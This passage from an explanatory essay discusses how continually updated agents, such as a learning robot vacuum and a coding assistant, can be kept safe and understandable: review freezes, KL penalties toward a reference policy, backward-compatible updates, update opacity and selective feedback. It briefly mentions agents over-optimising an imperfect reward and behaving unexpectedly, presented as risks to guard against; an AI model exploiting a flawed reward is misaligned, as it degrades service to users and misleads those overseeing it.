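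A stricter version freezes the policy between reviews. If the vacuum with the self-drifting owner averaged its feedback over 20 rounds and used the result for the next 20, its error would be about 0.09, compared with 0.06 with continual updates at a rate of 0.1. This modest increase in error is worth accepting if the review catches a faulty reward, which is one reason Cursor tests each version of Composer before release. Behdin and colleagues recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy in case the agent behaves unexpectedly. The fallback has to be an earlier version that still works with the current user, who may have lost the habits that suited it.

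Another approach is to penalise the agent for moving far from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of itself. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes this as common practice in training language models, where it helps to prevent them from over-optimising an imperfect reward. The penalty is a number c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

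reference probability × exp(reward/c).

Suppose the reference policy cleans at eight 80% of the time and at dawn 20% of the time, and the latest feedback gives dawn a reward of 1 and eight a reward of 0. With c at 1, the probability of cleaning at dawn rises to 40%. With c at 0.2, it rises to 97%. The larger penalty is useful if the software has wrongly treated a tired owner's silence as dislike of the old schedule, but it limits a needed change if a baby really is asleep at eight. This penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, whereas Mandal and colleagues' regulariser pulls it towards an even split.

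The protection also depends on keeping the reference fixed. If the company makes each new policy the reference for the next, and the feedback stays the same, the probability of cleaning at dawn rises from 20% to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four updates, even with c at 1. A fixed reference prevents this, but it becomes a poorer guide as the owner's life changes.

### Telling people that the agent has changed

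An update can improve an agent but leave its user worse off. Suppose a robot vacuum gets stuck under the sofa twice a week, and its owner learns to block the gap with a cushion. After an update, it gets stuck only once a week, but in a different place each time. The owner can't block these places in advance, so they have to rescue it more often than before. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in systems that advise people on high-stakes decisions. They found that standard training methods did not produce updates compatible with users' experience in any of three areas. They propose penalizing new errors during retraining, which may sacrifice some accuracy to keep errors where users expect them.

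*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how people and machines working together can perform worse after an update, then recover as people revise their expectations. It warns that people take longer to adjust if they can't tell what has changed, a problem it calls update opacity. An agent that updates every few hours may not leave enough time for this recovery. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea beyond retraining to other changes that affect a system's behaviour, such as a new interface or different oversight procedures.

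People may not notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied people who used face recognition to identify historical photographs. In an online experiment, the software switched between an old and a new model without notice. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website for American Civil War photographs could choose which model to use. Mohanty and colleagues report that people had difficulty noticing changes and developed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

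Telling people about an update takes little effort, but it may affect their trust more than their understanding. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites one study in which telling people about an update helped to restore their trust after a failure, and another in which people often kept their trust when an update had made the system worse. A notice does harm if it restores trust in an agent that has become worse. The paper's own experiment suggests showing people the old and new policies in a situation where they clearly differ, which takes more of their time. That is reasonable for a vacuum that updates monthly, but impractical for an agent that updates every two hours.

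### What a silent agent can't learn

All these remedies work on the feedback an agent receives, but the agent's own choices affect what feedback it gets. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses assistants that decide when to offer help. A user can reject a poor suggestion, but if the assistant stays silent, it can't observe whether the user wanted help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback and warn that rewarding accepted suggestions favours moments when people accept easily, at the expense of people who might have benefited at other times.

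Suppose a robot vacuum estimates a 20% chance that its owner wants it to clean in the afternoons. Each afternoon clean is worth 1 if the owner wants it and −1 if not, so the expected value is −0.6 and the vacuum stays in its dock. It gets no new feedback there, so further learning can't correct the estimate, and it will still be in its dock next year even if the owner would have liked afternoon cleaning. Cursor Tab has the same problem when it shows no suggestion, which is another reason to be wary of treating accepted suggestions as a complete reward.

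The vacuum could ask the owner. Tang and colleagues value a question by how much the answer is expected to improve later decisions, minus the burden of asking. Suppose the burden is 0.3 and the expected improvement is 0.2 per afternoon. If the answer settles only one afternoon, asking is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the vacuum shouldn't ask. If it settles ten afternoons, asking is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 = 1.7. The vacuum can also be right to wait and ask tomorrow, but only if better evidence is likely to appear in the meantime.

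Otherwise the vacuum could make occasional offers at random and record the probability of each. Suppose it makes an offer in 5% of the moments when it would normally stay silent, so that each response represents 20 such moments. If the owner accepts two of five offers, the best estimate is that they would have accepted 40% of the time, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. A precise estimate for one household would take months, and pooling data from many households would measure the average owner instead. Tang and colleagues would allow such experiments only where they are ethical and safe. They also insist that accepting a suggestion does not amount to giving permission to act, so the vacuum should test its guess by making an offer the owner can ignore rather than by starting to clean.
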